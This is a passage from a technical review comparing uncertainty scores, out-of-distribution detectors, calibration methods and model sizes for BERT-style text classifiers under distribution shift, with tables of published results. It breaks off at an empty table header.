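On adversarial duplicate detection, a two-class task, the area under the risk-coverage curve exceeds 60%. This means that, averaged over all coverages, more than 60% of the accepted answers were wrong, so declining the uncertain ones gave little protection. Varshney and colleagues attribute dropout's poor results here to the low accuracy of the individual predictions, since averaging can't fix an error that most of the predictions share.

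The results from Varshney and colleagues don't contradict the larger gains in mixed domains, because they evaluated the datasets separately and trained their error predictors only on original data. Kamath and colleagues found that the advantage disappears without a mixture of domains, and that examples from a second domain improve the error predictor.

More elaborate error predictors can also do worse than simple ones. Varshney and colleagues fine-tuned a second BERT model to predict errors from the full text, and it did worse than maximum probability in nearly all cases. With the SQuAD model on shifted data, the area rose from 46.7% to 60.3% (higher is worse). Running 30 dropout predictions instead of 10 helped only slightly more.

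### Disagreement is a less dependable score than the average

On original data, uncertainty scores based on several predictions usually pick out errors better than scores based on one. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) tested ELECTRA and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT. The table gives the ELECTRA results as areas under a risk-coverage curve. These areas are on a different scale from the percentages above, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

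| Score | Paraphrases (MRPC) | Sentiment (SST-2) | Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, one prediction | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 |
| Dropout, maximum of the average | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 |
| Dropout, variance | 14.0 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 14.2 | 13.0 | 45.1 |
| Ensemble, maximum of the average | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 |
| Ensemble, variance | 20.7 | 12.0 | 50.2 |

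In every case, the maximum of the average prediction clearly beat the maximum of a single prediction. Variance sometimes did slightly better, but the ensemble's variance did much worse than the maximum of its average prediction on two of the three tasks. On the paraphrase task, the researchers also simulated a person who correctly labels the 20% of texts with the highest uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 96.0% with dropout and a modified training loss, which was 1.3 points more than with maximum probability. None of these tests involved distribution shift.

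Variance worked reasonably well with dropout here but was the worst score in the test by Kamath and colleagues, probably because the tasks differ in the number of possible answers. In a two-class task, the average probability of the chosen class is at least 50%. A question-answering model chooses among many word sequences, and its best answer may have a probability of only 5%. The variance of a probability that averages 5% can't exceed 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for one that averages 50%. An answer that is almost certainly wrong can therefore have a low variance and be treated as reliable.

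### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In recent work on encoders, averaging has a further advantage after a shift. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained multilingual BERT to separate simple sentences from complex ones and compared ten uncertainty scores. The model's macro F1 fell from 0.83 on the original data to 0.68 on encyclopedia articles, some of them in languages absent from its fine-tuning data.

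On the original data, no score was clearly best. Declining to classify the 10% of texts with the lowest maximum probability raised macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. On shifted data, the gains from declining were smaller and less stable. Two scores computed from averaged dropout predictions, their maximum probability and their entropy, still worked comparatively well. Results varied widely for distance scores, which compare a text's vector with those of the training texts, and declining texts with high uncertainty by these scores sometimes lowered F1.

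Averaging 20 dropout predictions took about 21 seconds per test fold, compared with 1.6 seconds for one ordinary prediction. Khallaf and Sharoff also found almost no relation between a score's ECE and its AUROC for finding errors, with a tau between −0.17 and 0 in the five languages. Choosing a score for this purpose by its ECE would therefore have been little better than choosing at random.

In *UAT-LITE*, temperature scaling reliably lowered BERT's ECE on four datasets with strong shifts, but it did not always improve selective prediction, because the softer probabilities left fewer answers above a fixed high threshold. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library, includes a test of BERT on film reviews. In that test, ensembles gave the best results overall, while dropout improved only the detection of shifted text. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports on medical devices, found fine-tuned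 models more reliable for selective prediction than models that reason at length before answering.

### How strong a shift the scores can withstand

Accuracy loss is a poor predictor of how well an uncertainty score still ranks errors. BERT with DDU lost about 3 points of accuracy on Danish tweets, but its tau fell by more than half. The SQuAD model lost 33 to 63 points on other datasets, yet maximum probability still achieved 64% of the possible improvement on the mixtures.

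For ordinary changes of domain, averaged maximum probability has the best support, and plain maximum probability is a reasonable choice when extra predictions would take too much compute. An error predictor is worth training if the user expects a mixture and has labelled examples from a second domain. For adversarial texts, none of these methods is worth the extra effort.

These studies don't show what happens between these cases, because none of them increased the strength of one shift step by step while measuring how well each score ranked errors. Kamath and colleagues came closest by varying the share of unfamiliar questions, but that changes how often the shift occurs, not how strong it is. The graded tests with typos and replaced words measured accuracy and ECE at each level, but these don't show whether BERT's confidence still ranked its wrong answers below its right ones when 20% or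 40% of the text had changed.

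## Which scores recognise unfamiliar text?

Recognising unfamiliar text is a different task from finding errors, because a text can be unlike the training data and still get the right label. Scores based on general properties of the text are best at detecting a change of subject or style, while scores from a fine-tuned classifier are better at detecting new classes.

In this section, AUROC is the chance that a random shifted text is scored as more unfamiliar than a random original one. The miss rate is the share of shifted texts that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the original texts. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 50% and a miss rate of 95%.

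### Perplexity, distance, density and energy

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 10%, 20% and 1% to the four tokens of a text, the perplexity is 10, as if the model had chosen among ten equally likely tokens each time. BERT reads in both directions, so computing perplexity requires a separate generative model, usually one fine-tuned on the original texts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that perplexity is closely related to how often a text's word sequences occur in the pretraining data.

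Dividing by n is essential because every extra token lowers a text's total probability. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* also tested the undivided total, with long IMDb reviews as the original data and short film-review sentences (SST-2) as the shifted data. AUROC was close to zero because the long familiar reviews received lower totals than the short unfamiliar sentences.

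Mahalanobis distance uses the encoder's vector h for the text. It compares h with the mean vector μₖ of each class and keeps the smallest result:

d(h) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

The covariance matrix S describes how much the training vectors vary around their class means in each direction. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and the class means are at (0, 0) and (10, 0). Around each mean, the standard deviation is 2 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second. A text at (3, 0) scores 3²/2² = 2.25. A text at (0, 2) is closer to (0, 0) in a straight line, but it scores 2²/0.5² = 16 because training texts hardly vary in that direction.

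A Gaussian mixture treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud and adds up the densities of the clouds at h:

p(h) = Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, S)

Here πₖ is the share of class k. With two equally common classes, the density at (3, 0) is about 970 times the density at (0, 2). Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance from h to, say, the tenth-closest training text, so they do not assume bell-shaped clouds.

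Energy uses the classifier's raw scores. With the temperature set to 1, as in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), it is

E = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Higher energy means a less familiar text. The film review with raw scores of 3, 1 and −1 has an energy of −3.14. Energy ranks texts in the same order as the Dempster-Shafer metric from the previous section.

### Why confidence ignores the background

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* explains why confidence can miss a change of subject. Let s be the semantic features of a text, which bear on the label, and b its background features, which don't. Assume that b has the same distribution in every class and is independent of s within each class. Bayes' rule then gives

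P(y | x) ∝ P(s | y) × P(b | y) × P(y) = P(s | y) × P(b) × P(y) ∝ P(s | y) × P(y)

P(b) is the same for every class, so it cancels out when the class probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. An ideal classifier would therefore be equally confident about a film review and a restaurant review that express the same opinion in the same words. The probability of the whole text, P(s) × P(b), however, falls if either part is unusual.

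The study first checked this on simulated data with two classes. Confidence did no better than chance at detecting background shifts of any size, because the best classifier gives background features no weight. The study then compared the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the perplexity of a GPT-2 model of similar size.

Confidence was better than perplexity at recognising text from unseen classes. For a model trained on the five most common topics in a news collection, the AUROC for detecting the other 36 topics was 78.9% with confidence and 60.2% with perplexity. When the original data was Wikipedia articles from four classes and the shifted data came from ten other classes, the AUROC was 88.8% with confidence and 75.4% with perplexity.

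When the background changed, perplexity did better in 11 of 12 cases:

| Original → shifted data | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
| IMDb → Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| Yelp → IMDb | 86.6 | 61.8 | −5.0 |
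| SNLI → RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| RTE → SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| RTE → MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | +2.2 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | −4.4 |
| MNLI → RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

Perplexity also recognised unfamiliar text better than confidence did in all 20 shifts between five genres of MNLI, such as fiction and telephone calls. Confidence never scored above 59.2% in these shifts. A model trained on articles from the magazine Slate was more accurate on each of the other four genres than on Slate itself, so low confidence on those genres would have been the wrong response.

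The study's graded tests showed the same division. Adding more unrelated words to film reviews made perplexity better at separating the shifted set from the original, while confidence responded much less. Withholding more news topics from training made confidence better at recognising them, while perplexity responded less.

### Texts built around misleading cues

Both scores did badly on most texts designed to expose a model's shortcuts. The first row below uses film reviews that people minimally edited to reverse the opinion. The other rows test natural language inference, with MNLI as the original data.

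| Altered texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews edited to reverse the opinion | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| Templates with high word overlap but no entailment (HANS) | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| "and false is not true" added | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| "and true is true" added once | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| Spelling errors in one word | 43.9 | 57.7 |
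| A word replaced by its opposite | 4.5 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 27.5 | 75.8 |

Confidence is a poor signal of unfamiliar text when a cue that worked in training is still present but no longer indicates the right label. For instance, a model that compares two sentences by the words they share gives a confident wrong answer when the one word that differs reverses the meaning.

Perplexity has a different weakness in that it is low for repetitive text, which language models find easy to predict. Its AUROC for opposites was 4.5%, meaning that the altered texts almost always looked more familiar than the originals, because their two sentences are nearly identical. Someone could get an unfamiliar text past a perplexity check by adding repeated phrases. A simple word-count classifier trained on examples of both kinds of text reached an AUROC of at least 96% on each inference test, so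 the failures on those tests weren't due to the changes being undetectable.

### Distances in a fine-tuned encoder

Mahalanobis distance usually recognises unseen classes better than confidence does, if there is enough training data. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on requests to voice assistants and tested it on requests outside the known intents. Using Mahalanobis distance instead of confidence lowered the miss rate from 12.5% to 7.3% on CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents; from 1.8% to 1.0% on ROSTD; and from 18.2% to 11.2% on SNIPS.

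The improvement comes from the way fine-tuning arranges the vectors. On CLINC150, the class means were almost at right angles to each other and about equally long, and each known request was close to the mean of its class. The known requests therefore varied mostly within roughly 150 of the 768 dimensions. Unknown requests had larger components in the remaining dimensions. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so even a small departure in those dimensions adds a lot to the distance, as it did for the text at (0, 2) in the example. Straight-line distance did much worse.

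The distance still fails for unfamiliar requests that are close in meaning to a known intent. A model trained with an intent for sending text messages but none for reading them accepted "read my friend's text message". Podolskiy and colleagues also traced some of the worst apparent errors to wrong labels, such as a request for today's weather forecast marked as unknown even though weather was a known intent.

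Mahalanobis distance relies on a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few training examples. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained RoBERTa on five examples for each of ROSTD's 12 intents. Sixty vectors are too few to determine how 768 dimensions vary, so the matrix has no inverse, and the usual substitute for the inverse is unreliable. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 85.1%, below the 92.1% for confidence. Shrinkage, which mixes the matrix with a small amount of equal variance in every direction, raised the AUROC to 94.4%, about level with energy at 93.9%.

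### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning makes it easier to recognise texts from unseen classes but harder to recognise texts from a new source. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured both effects with RoBERTa, using four tests in which the source of the texts changed and four with unseen classes. The table gives average miss rates, so lower is better.

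| Score | Changed background | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Energy | 89.1% | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned encoder | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained encoder | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned encoder | 81.0% | 32.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, pretrained encoder | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| Both Mahalanobis distances combined | 36.9% | 36.1% |

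Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning discards information that the task doesn't need. IMDb reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences 19, so length alone almost separates the two datasets. As the model was fine-tuned on SST-2, a text's length became harder to predict from its vector, and IMDb reviews became harder to detect.

The combined score puts the two Mahalanobis distances on a common scale and averages them. It is the most balanced choice when the type of shift is unknown, but it requires a second pass through the pretrained encoder. Results on individual tests can differ greatly from the average. The distance in the pretrained encoder missed almost none of the shifted texts in one sentiment test but 74% of them in one test on toxic comments. It was also less effective in BERT than in RoBERTa, and in BERT it missed 61% of the texts with a changed background.

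Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found an even sharper contrast. With newsgroup posts as the original data, Mahalanobis distance in a pretrained RoBERTa missed none of the sentence pairs from RTE, but after ordinary fine-tuning it missed 28.5%. When the shifted data were news articles on unseen topics, the pretrained model missed 93.9% and the fine-tuned one 46.7%. Before fine-tuning, texts from one domain form a single cluster, so a new topic doesn't stand out. Fine-tuning divides the cluster by class. The perfect result on RTE is less useful than it looks, because few users would send such pairs to a classifier of newsgroup posts.

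### Adding distance to the confidence itself

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds familiarity into the probabilities instead of using a separate alarm. The method replaces the softmax with

pₖ = (2 + q)^(d × zₖ) / Σⱼ (2 + q)^(d × zⱼ)

The value q is the number of training texts in a row, starting from the nearest, that the model labelled correctly and with the same label as the new text. For each true class, some share of the held-out texts are further from their nearest training text than the new text is from its own, and the factor d is the lowest of these shares. It is therefore near 1 for a very familiar text and 0 for one further away than any held-out text.

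If two classes have raw scores of 1 and 0, the softmax always gives the first class 73%. The new formula gives it 91% when q = 98 and d = 0.5, 52% when q = 0 and d = 0.1, and exactly 50% when d = 0. A nearby training text counts for little if the model misclassified it, so the formula combines unfamiliarity with evidence about errors.

Schmaltz tested the method on generative models, not on BERT-style encoders. A small network on top of Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion weights) was trained to classify sentiment in film reviews and then tested on social-media posts. With an ordinary softmax and a 95% threshold, it answered about a tenth of the posts and got 85% of those right. The new method, which had a stricter rule for accepting answers, got every accepted answer right but accepted fewer than 2% of the posts. On film reviews, it answered about 68%, compared with 84% for the softmax, and both were 99%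 accurate on the reviews they answered. The new method's reliability under shift therefore came mostly from declining to answer. In a test on factual statements, the method found no acceptable threshold for the larger model Mixtral and declined to answer at all.

### Problems that newer comparisons have found

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide what makes it unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Familiar texts have vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar ones have vectors near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. The paper's method learns which tokens to weight more heavily. For a news summariser, its average miss rate over four other sources was 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance. The improvement was largest on news from other publishers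 (CNN and the Daily Mail), where the miss rate fell from 92.2% to 12.9%.

Unfamiliarity is also a poor substitute for other properties that users care about, such as safety, since a harmful request can be written in ordinary language. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores as detectors of unsafe text, and all three had false positive rates above 80%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic objection: confidence measures whether the choice between known labels is clear, and distance measures whether the vector is unusual, but neither measures whether the text came from another source. When BART, a model with both an encoder and a text generator, was trained on MNLI, uncertainty-based scores missed more than 92% of the texts from two other datasets.

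Better density estimates don't solve this. Suppose a feature averages 0 in the original data and 2 in the shifted data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Values of −2 and 2 are equally rare in the original data, so they get the same density score. But in the shifted data, a value of 2 is about 3,000 times as common as −2. Using that difference requires knowing something about the shifted data. When Li and colleagues made a Gaussian mixture fit the original image vectors worse and worse, it got steadily better at detecting shifted images.

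### Choosing a score, and why an alarm doesn't estimate accuracy

For unseen classes, the best-supported choice is a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance in the fine-tuned encoder, with shrinkage for Mahalanobis if there are few examples. For a new source or style, the same distances work better in the pretrained encoder, and perplexity is an alternative. When users can't predict the shift, it makes sense to combine distances from both encoders. None of these scores is dependable against misleading cues.

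Even a score that detects unfamiliar text very well can be a poor guide to how many answers are wrong. In the twelve moves with a changed background, the rank correlation between AUROC and the loss of accuracy was only 0.20 for perplexity, but it was 0.83 for confidence, which separated the datasets best where accuracy had fallen most. The moves share datasets, so these correlations are rough, but they show that confidence often stayed high because the answers were still right. Its apparent weakness at detecting unfamiliar text is therefore partly an advantage.

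Rejecting every text flagged as unfamiliar can discard many correct predictions. A perplexity threshold that flags 95% of the Yelp reviews flags only 5.2% of the original SST-2 sentences, so it separates the two datasets very well. But the classifier would have labelled at least 94% of those flagged reviews correctly, and a user who rejected them would lose those correct labels.

In image classifiers, a score can also detect unfamiliar inputs without detecting errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that the detector GRAM distinguished unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 89.67%, and from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of 89.66%. Its AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was 50.03%.

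## Do larger models, other losses or averaging reduce the damage?

Larger encoders usually have lower calibration error in a new domain than smaller ones, largely because they get more answers right. Training losses that discourage extreme probabilities also help. Averaging several fine-tuned encoders helps less than experiments on older networks suggested, and fitting a single temperature often helps more than averaging.

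### Four choices compared on the same tasks

The broadest comparison comes from Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*. They built 120 classifiers that differed in the encoder, its size, the method for adjusting the probabilities, and the fine-tuning loss, and ran six trials with different random seeds. For sentiment, they trained the classifiers on IMDb film reviews and tested them on Yelp restaurant reviews. For inference, they trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, and for commonsense reasoning, they trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG.

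| Choice | Options | ECE on original data | ECE on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa, DeBERTa | Highest for BERT | Higher for all five; XLNet's rose most, ELECTRA's was the lowest or close to it |
| Size | 109–140 million or 335–350 million weights | Slightly higher for large models, except on SWAG, where it was much lower | Lower for large models |
| Adjustment | Temperature scaling, dropout (10 predictions), ensemble (5 models), variational last layer (50 predictions) | Smaller improvements | Temperature scaling helped most, then dropout, then the ensemble; the variational layer did harm |
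| Loss (smaller BERT only) | Ordinary loss, Brier, focal, label smoothing, MMCE | Lower than on new data for ordinary, focal and MMCE | Lower than on original data for Brier and label smoothing |

MMCE adds a kernel-based penalty for miscalibration to the ordinary loss. Across both kinds of data, focal loss, label smoothing and MMCE gave better calibration than the ordinary loss or the Brier loss.

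Xiao and colleagues suggest that the newer encoders beat BERT on the original data because they were pretrained on more text (85 or 161 gigabytes, against 16 for BERT). But XLNet was also pretrained on 161 gigabytes, and its calibration worsened most when the data shifted. The encoders also differ in their pretraining task. ELECTRA learns to spot tokens that another model has replaced, so it sees no blanked-out tokens and learns from every position in the text. Xiao and colleagues offer both features as reasons for its success. The absence of blanks can't be enough, since XLNet, which predicts the tokens in varying orders, has none either.

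Temperature scaling worked better here than in Desai and Durrett's HellaSWAG experiments, probably because these models were more overconfident on their original data.

Xiao and colleagues did not vary the degree of any one shift. Their three shifts range from one that hardly affects accuracy (IMDb to Yelp) to one that reduces BERT's accuracy almost to chance (SWAG to HellaSWAG), but the tasks differ too, so the three can't be treated as degrees of the same shift. The ranking of the methods could change as a single shift grows stronger, as it did for ensembles on the cloudy satellite images described earlier.

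### What size does

Dan and Roth (2021) tested much smaller models in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*. They compared five versions of BERT, from 4 million to 110 million weights, all pretrained on the same data. They also tested ALBERT, which has as many layers as BERT-base but only 12 million weights, because its layers share them. They trained models on SNLI and tested them on MNLI, and trained models on Quora questions and tested them on tweets, as Desai and Durrett did. Each result is the average of five runs.

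| Layers × vector length | Accuracy on MNLI | ECE on MNLI, raw | ECE on MNLI, scaled | Accuracy on tweets | ECE on tweets, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 128 | 47.7% | 0.196 | 0.183 | 86.0% | 0.089 |
| 4 × 256 | 56.6% | 0.156 | 0.129 | 86.3% | 0.100 |
| 4 × 512 | 57.6% | 0.146 | 0.112 | 86.9% | 0.090 |
| 8 × 512 | 63.1% | 0.154 | 0.094 | 86.6% | 0.088 |
| 12 × 768 (ALBERT) | 67.1% | 0.084 | 0.081 | 86.9% | 0.081 |
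| 12 × 768 (BERT-base) | 69.9% | 0.073 | 0.041 | 87.4% | 0.076 |

On SNLI, the smallest and largest models were about equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.026 and 0.027. On MNLI, the small model's ECE rose to 0.196, while the large model's rose only to 0.073. A user could not have predicted this gap from the SNLI figures. Someone who picks a compact model because it does nearly as well on the original data may therefore see its performance degrade much more after a shift.

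The number of weights alone is a poor predictor of how well a model handles the shift. ALBERT has about a ninth of BERT-base's weights but nearly matches its raw ECE in both new domains. On tweets, size made little difference to accuracy or calibration. The smallest model was more accurate on tweets (86.0%) than on Quora (84.2%), but its ECE almost tripled, from 0.031 to 0.089.

Results on images are similar. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that larger ones were slightly worse calibrated on original images but better calibrated on shifted ones. Pretraining on more images did not improve calibration. After temperature scaling, one network's ECE on original images was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million.

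### What pretraining does

Pretraining reduces the loss of accuracy more reliably than increasing model size does. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT and its successors with older networks on seven datasets, measuring accuracy and similar scores but not calibration. The table shows three of the shifts it tested. The older network is an LSTM in the first two rows and DocumentQA, a reading-comprehension model, in the third.

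| Move | Older network | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb to SST-2 (sentiment, accuracy) | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Headlines to news sentences (similarity, correlation × 100) | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| CNN to Daily Mail (reading, exact answers) | 39.0 → 29.7 | 53.2 → 46.7 | 67.2 → 59.8 | 71.5 → 72.2 |

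BERT-large lost at least as much as BERT-base in all three rows. It still scored higher on the new data in two of them, because it started from a higher score. So whether a larger model is "more robust" depends on whether the user cares about the drop or the final score. Part of the drop in the third row comes from harder questions, since models trained on the Daily Mail scored higher on CNN than on their own test set, except RoBERTa, which scored the same.

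DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, lost 10.2 points when moved from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT-base lost 6.6. On restaurant reviews of different cuisines, DistilBERT was as robust as the other models, so compression does not always reduce robustness.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied data and the pretraining task itself both contribute to the robustness of pretrained models. They reject higher accuracy alone as the explanation, since higher accuracy on the original data doesn't reliably narrow the gap. The quantity of text doesn't fully explain the robustness either, because BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, the word vectors used in several of the older networks, came from about 840 billion.

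They also tested whether confidence falls on text unrelated to the task, by giving classifiers trained on film reviews text from five unrelated datasets. The AUROC for detecting this text by the classifier's low confidence averaged 54% for a word-count model, 49% for an LSTM, 88.1% for BERT-base and 88.4% for BERT-large. The word-count model scored 17% on newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about a newsgroup post than about a film review. Pretraining removed this failure, but BERT-large did almost no better than BERT-base, despite being three times the size.

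### Focal loss

The ordinary fine-tuning loss keeps rewarding a model for raising a probability that is already high. Focal loss removes most of that reward:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss. Xiao and colleagues used γ = 5 for texts on which p was below 20% and γ = 3 for the rest.

The slope of the loss determines how hard training pushes the correct class's raw score upwards. With γ = 3, the push is 38% as strong as under the ordinary loss when p is 50%, 9% as strong at 70%, and 0.4% as strong at 90%. Training then concentrates on texts the model still gets wrong or is unsure about, and the gaps between the classes' raw scores stop growing on the other texts.

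Focal loss also makes the model less confident on ambiguous texts. Suppose that 80% of the training texts with a certain wording are positive and the rest are negative. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives these texts an 80% probability of being positive, but focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at 59%. A model that minimised focal loss perfectly would therefore be underconfident on its original data. In practice, fine-tuning tends to make models overconfident, because a large encoder can memorise its training labels, so the two errors partly cancel. Any remaining underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence that a distribution shift adds.

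This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' results for BERT, where focal loss gave a competitively low ECE on both original and new data in all three tasks. Models trained with label smoothing are worse calibrated on original data than on new data, because label smoothing caps confidence on every text. Focal loss also gave the best separation between original and new texts by confidence, though no loss separated them well on sentiment or inference. This separation is of doubtful value for restaurant reviews, because the models classified them about as accurately as film reviews.

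The experiment compared the five losses on one encoder of one size. It does not show whether focal loss adds much to ELECTRA or to a large model, or whether it still helps after temperature scaling.

### Why an ensemble of fine-tuned encoders gains less

Ensembles performed best under strong shift on most measures in the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, whose networks did not start from a pretrained language model. Xiao and colleagues found ensembles less effective than temperature scaling or dropout, and suggest that the members are too similar because they all start from the same pretrained weights.

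A short calculation shows why resemblance matters. Suppose that each of M members gives a probability that misses the right one by a random error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

(1/M²) × [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

The first term in the square brackets on the left comes from the members' own variances, and the second from the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of members. The table gives the remaining variance as a share of a single member's.

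| Correlation between members | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90% |

Averaging five models removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five models removes 8%, and averaging any number of models removes at most 10%.

The squared error of the average probability equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their probabilities. The first section described five members that gave a restaurant review probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30% for "positive". If the review is positive, the members' mean squared error is 0.177 and their variance is 0.075, so the average of 68% has a squared error of 0.102. Members that share a starting point might give another review 95%, 94%, 92%, 90% and 89%. Their variance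 is 0.0005, so averaging barely reduces the error. If this second review is negative, the ensemble is wrong with 92% confidence.

An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it falls below that average only where they disagree about the probabilities. Averaging therefore does not remove overconfidence that all members share. Temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 lowers confidence on all texts, including those where the members agree.

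Some evidence supports the explanation. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* reports results on IMDb reviews for small five-layer transformers that did not start from a shared language model such as BERT. Ensembling them reduced ECE from an average of 0.070 for a single model to 0.024 and raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.3%. This is a large gain, but it was measured only on original data.

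It is harder to explain why dropout lowered ECE more than the ensemble did. Dropout's ten predictions all come from one fine-tuned model, so their errors should be at least as closely related as those of five separately fine-tuned models. Correlated errors may therefore explain the ensemble's small gain, but not the whole ranking of methods. Perhaps switching off random units makes the probabilities less extreme on most texts, much as raising the temperature does. On HellaSWAG, however, dropout and the variational last layer lowered the error rate but left the models overconfident.

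Xiao and colleagues did not measure how correlated the ensemble members' errors were. A direct test would compare five members fine-tuned from one checkpoint with five fine-tuned from different checkpoints, matched for individual accuracy, and measure the correlation of their errors and the ECE at each severity.

The variational last layer may have failed for a separate reason, which is that it varies the weights of the classifier on top but not those of the encoder. If the encoder turns an unfamiliar text into a vector like those of familiar texts, varying the last layer cannot distinguish them.

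Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2022) reported more favourable results for ensembles in *Benchmarking Scalable Predictive Uncertainty in Text Classification*. They tested pretrained transformers and convolutional networks, an older design that reads short stretches of text, on six datasets. An ensemble combined with Concrete Dropout, which learns the dropout rate during training, did best on calibration in the original domain, classification across domains and robustness to new classes, even with fewer members. If the problem with ensembles is that their members are too alike, adding dropout is a sensible remedy because it gives them a second source of variation.

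In a summary of that work, Van Landeghem also reports that pretrained transformers were very poor at detecting new classes. The 88% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for BERT was for unfamiliar texts from entirely different collections. A new class within a collection is closer to the known classes, sharing their style and much of their vocabulary.

Another drawback of averaging is the extra computation. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (Holm, Wright and Augenstein, 2022) found that an efficient version of dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but the plain softmax was competitive and sometimes better, with much less computation.

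### Higher accuracy or more honest confidence?

A model's ECE can fall because the model has become less confident or because it is right more often at the same confidence. Xiao et al. and Minderer et al. both found that models with fewer errors under shift also tend to have lower calibration error. This correlation helps when choosing a model, but it doesn't show which of the two causes is responsible.

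The figures from Dan and Roth make it possible to roughly separate the effects of accuracy and confidence on ECE. As with the misspelt tweets, mean confidence was probably close to its upper limit of accuracy plus ECE, since softer probabilities lowered ECE for every model. On MNLI, that limit is 67.4% for the smallest model and 77.1% for BERT-base. If both models were at the limit, BERT-base was about 10 points more confident than the smallest model but 22 points more accurate, so its ECE was lower because of its greater accuracy, not because it was more cautious. Higher accuracy does not always come with lower ECE, however. The eight-layer model was 5.5 points more accurate than the four-layer model with vectors of the same length, but its ECE was slightly higher.

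Temperature scaling is the cleanest case of the opposite kind, because it can't change accuracy at all. Any reduction in ECE is a gain in honesty. For other methods, the best evidence comes from pairs of models that happen to perform about equally well on the shifted data:

| Pair, tested on new data | Performance | ECE |
|---|---|---|
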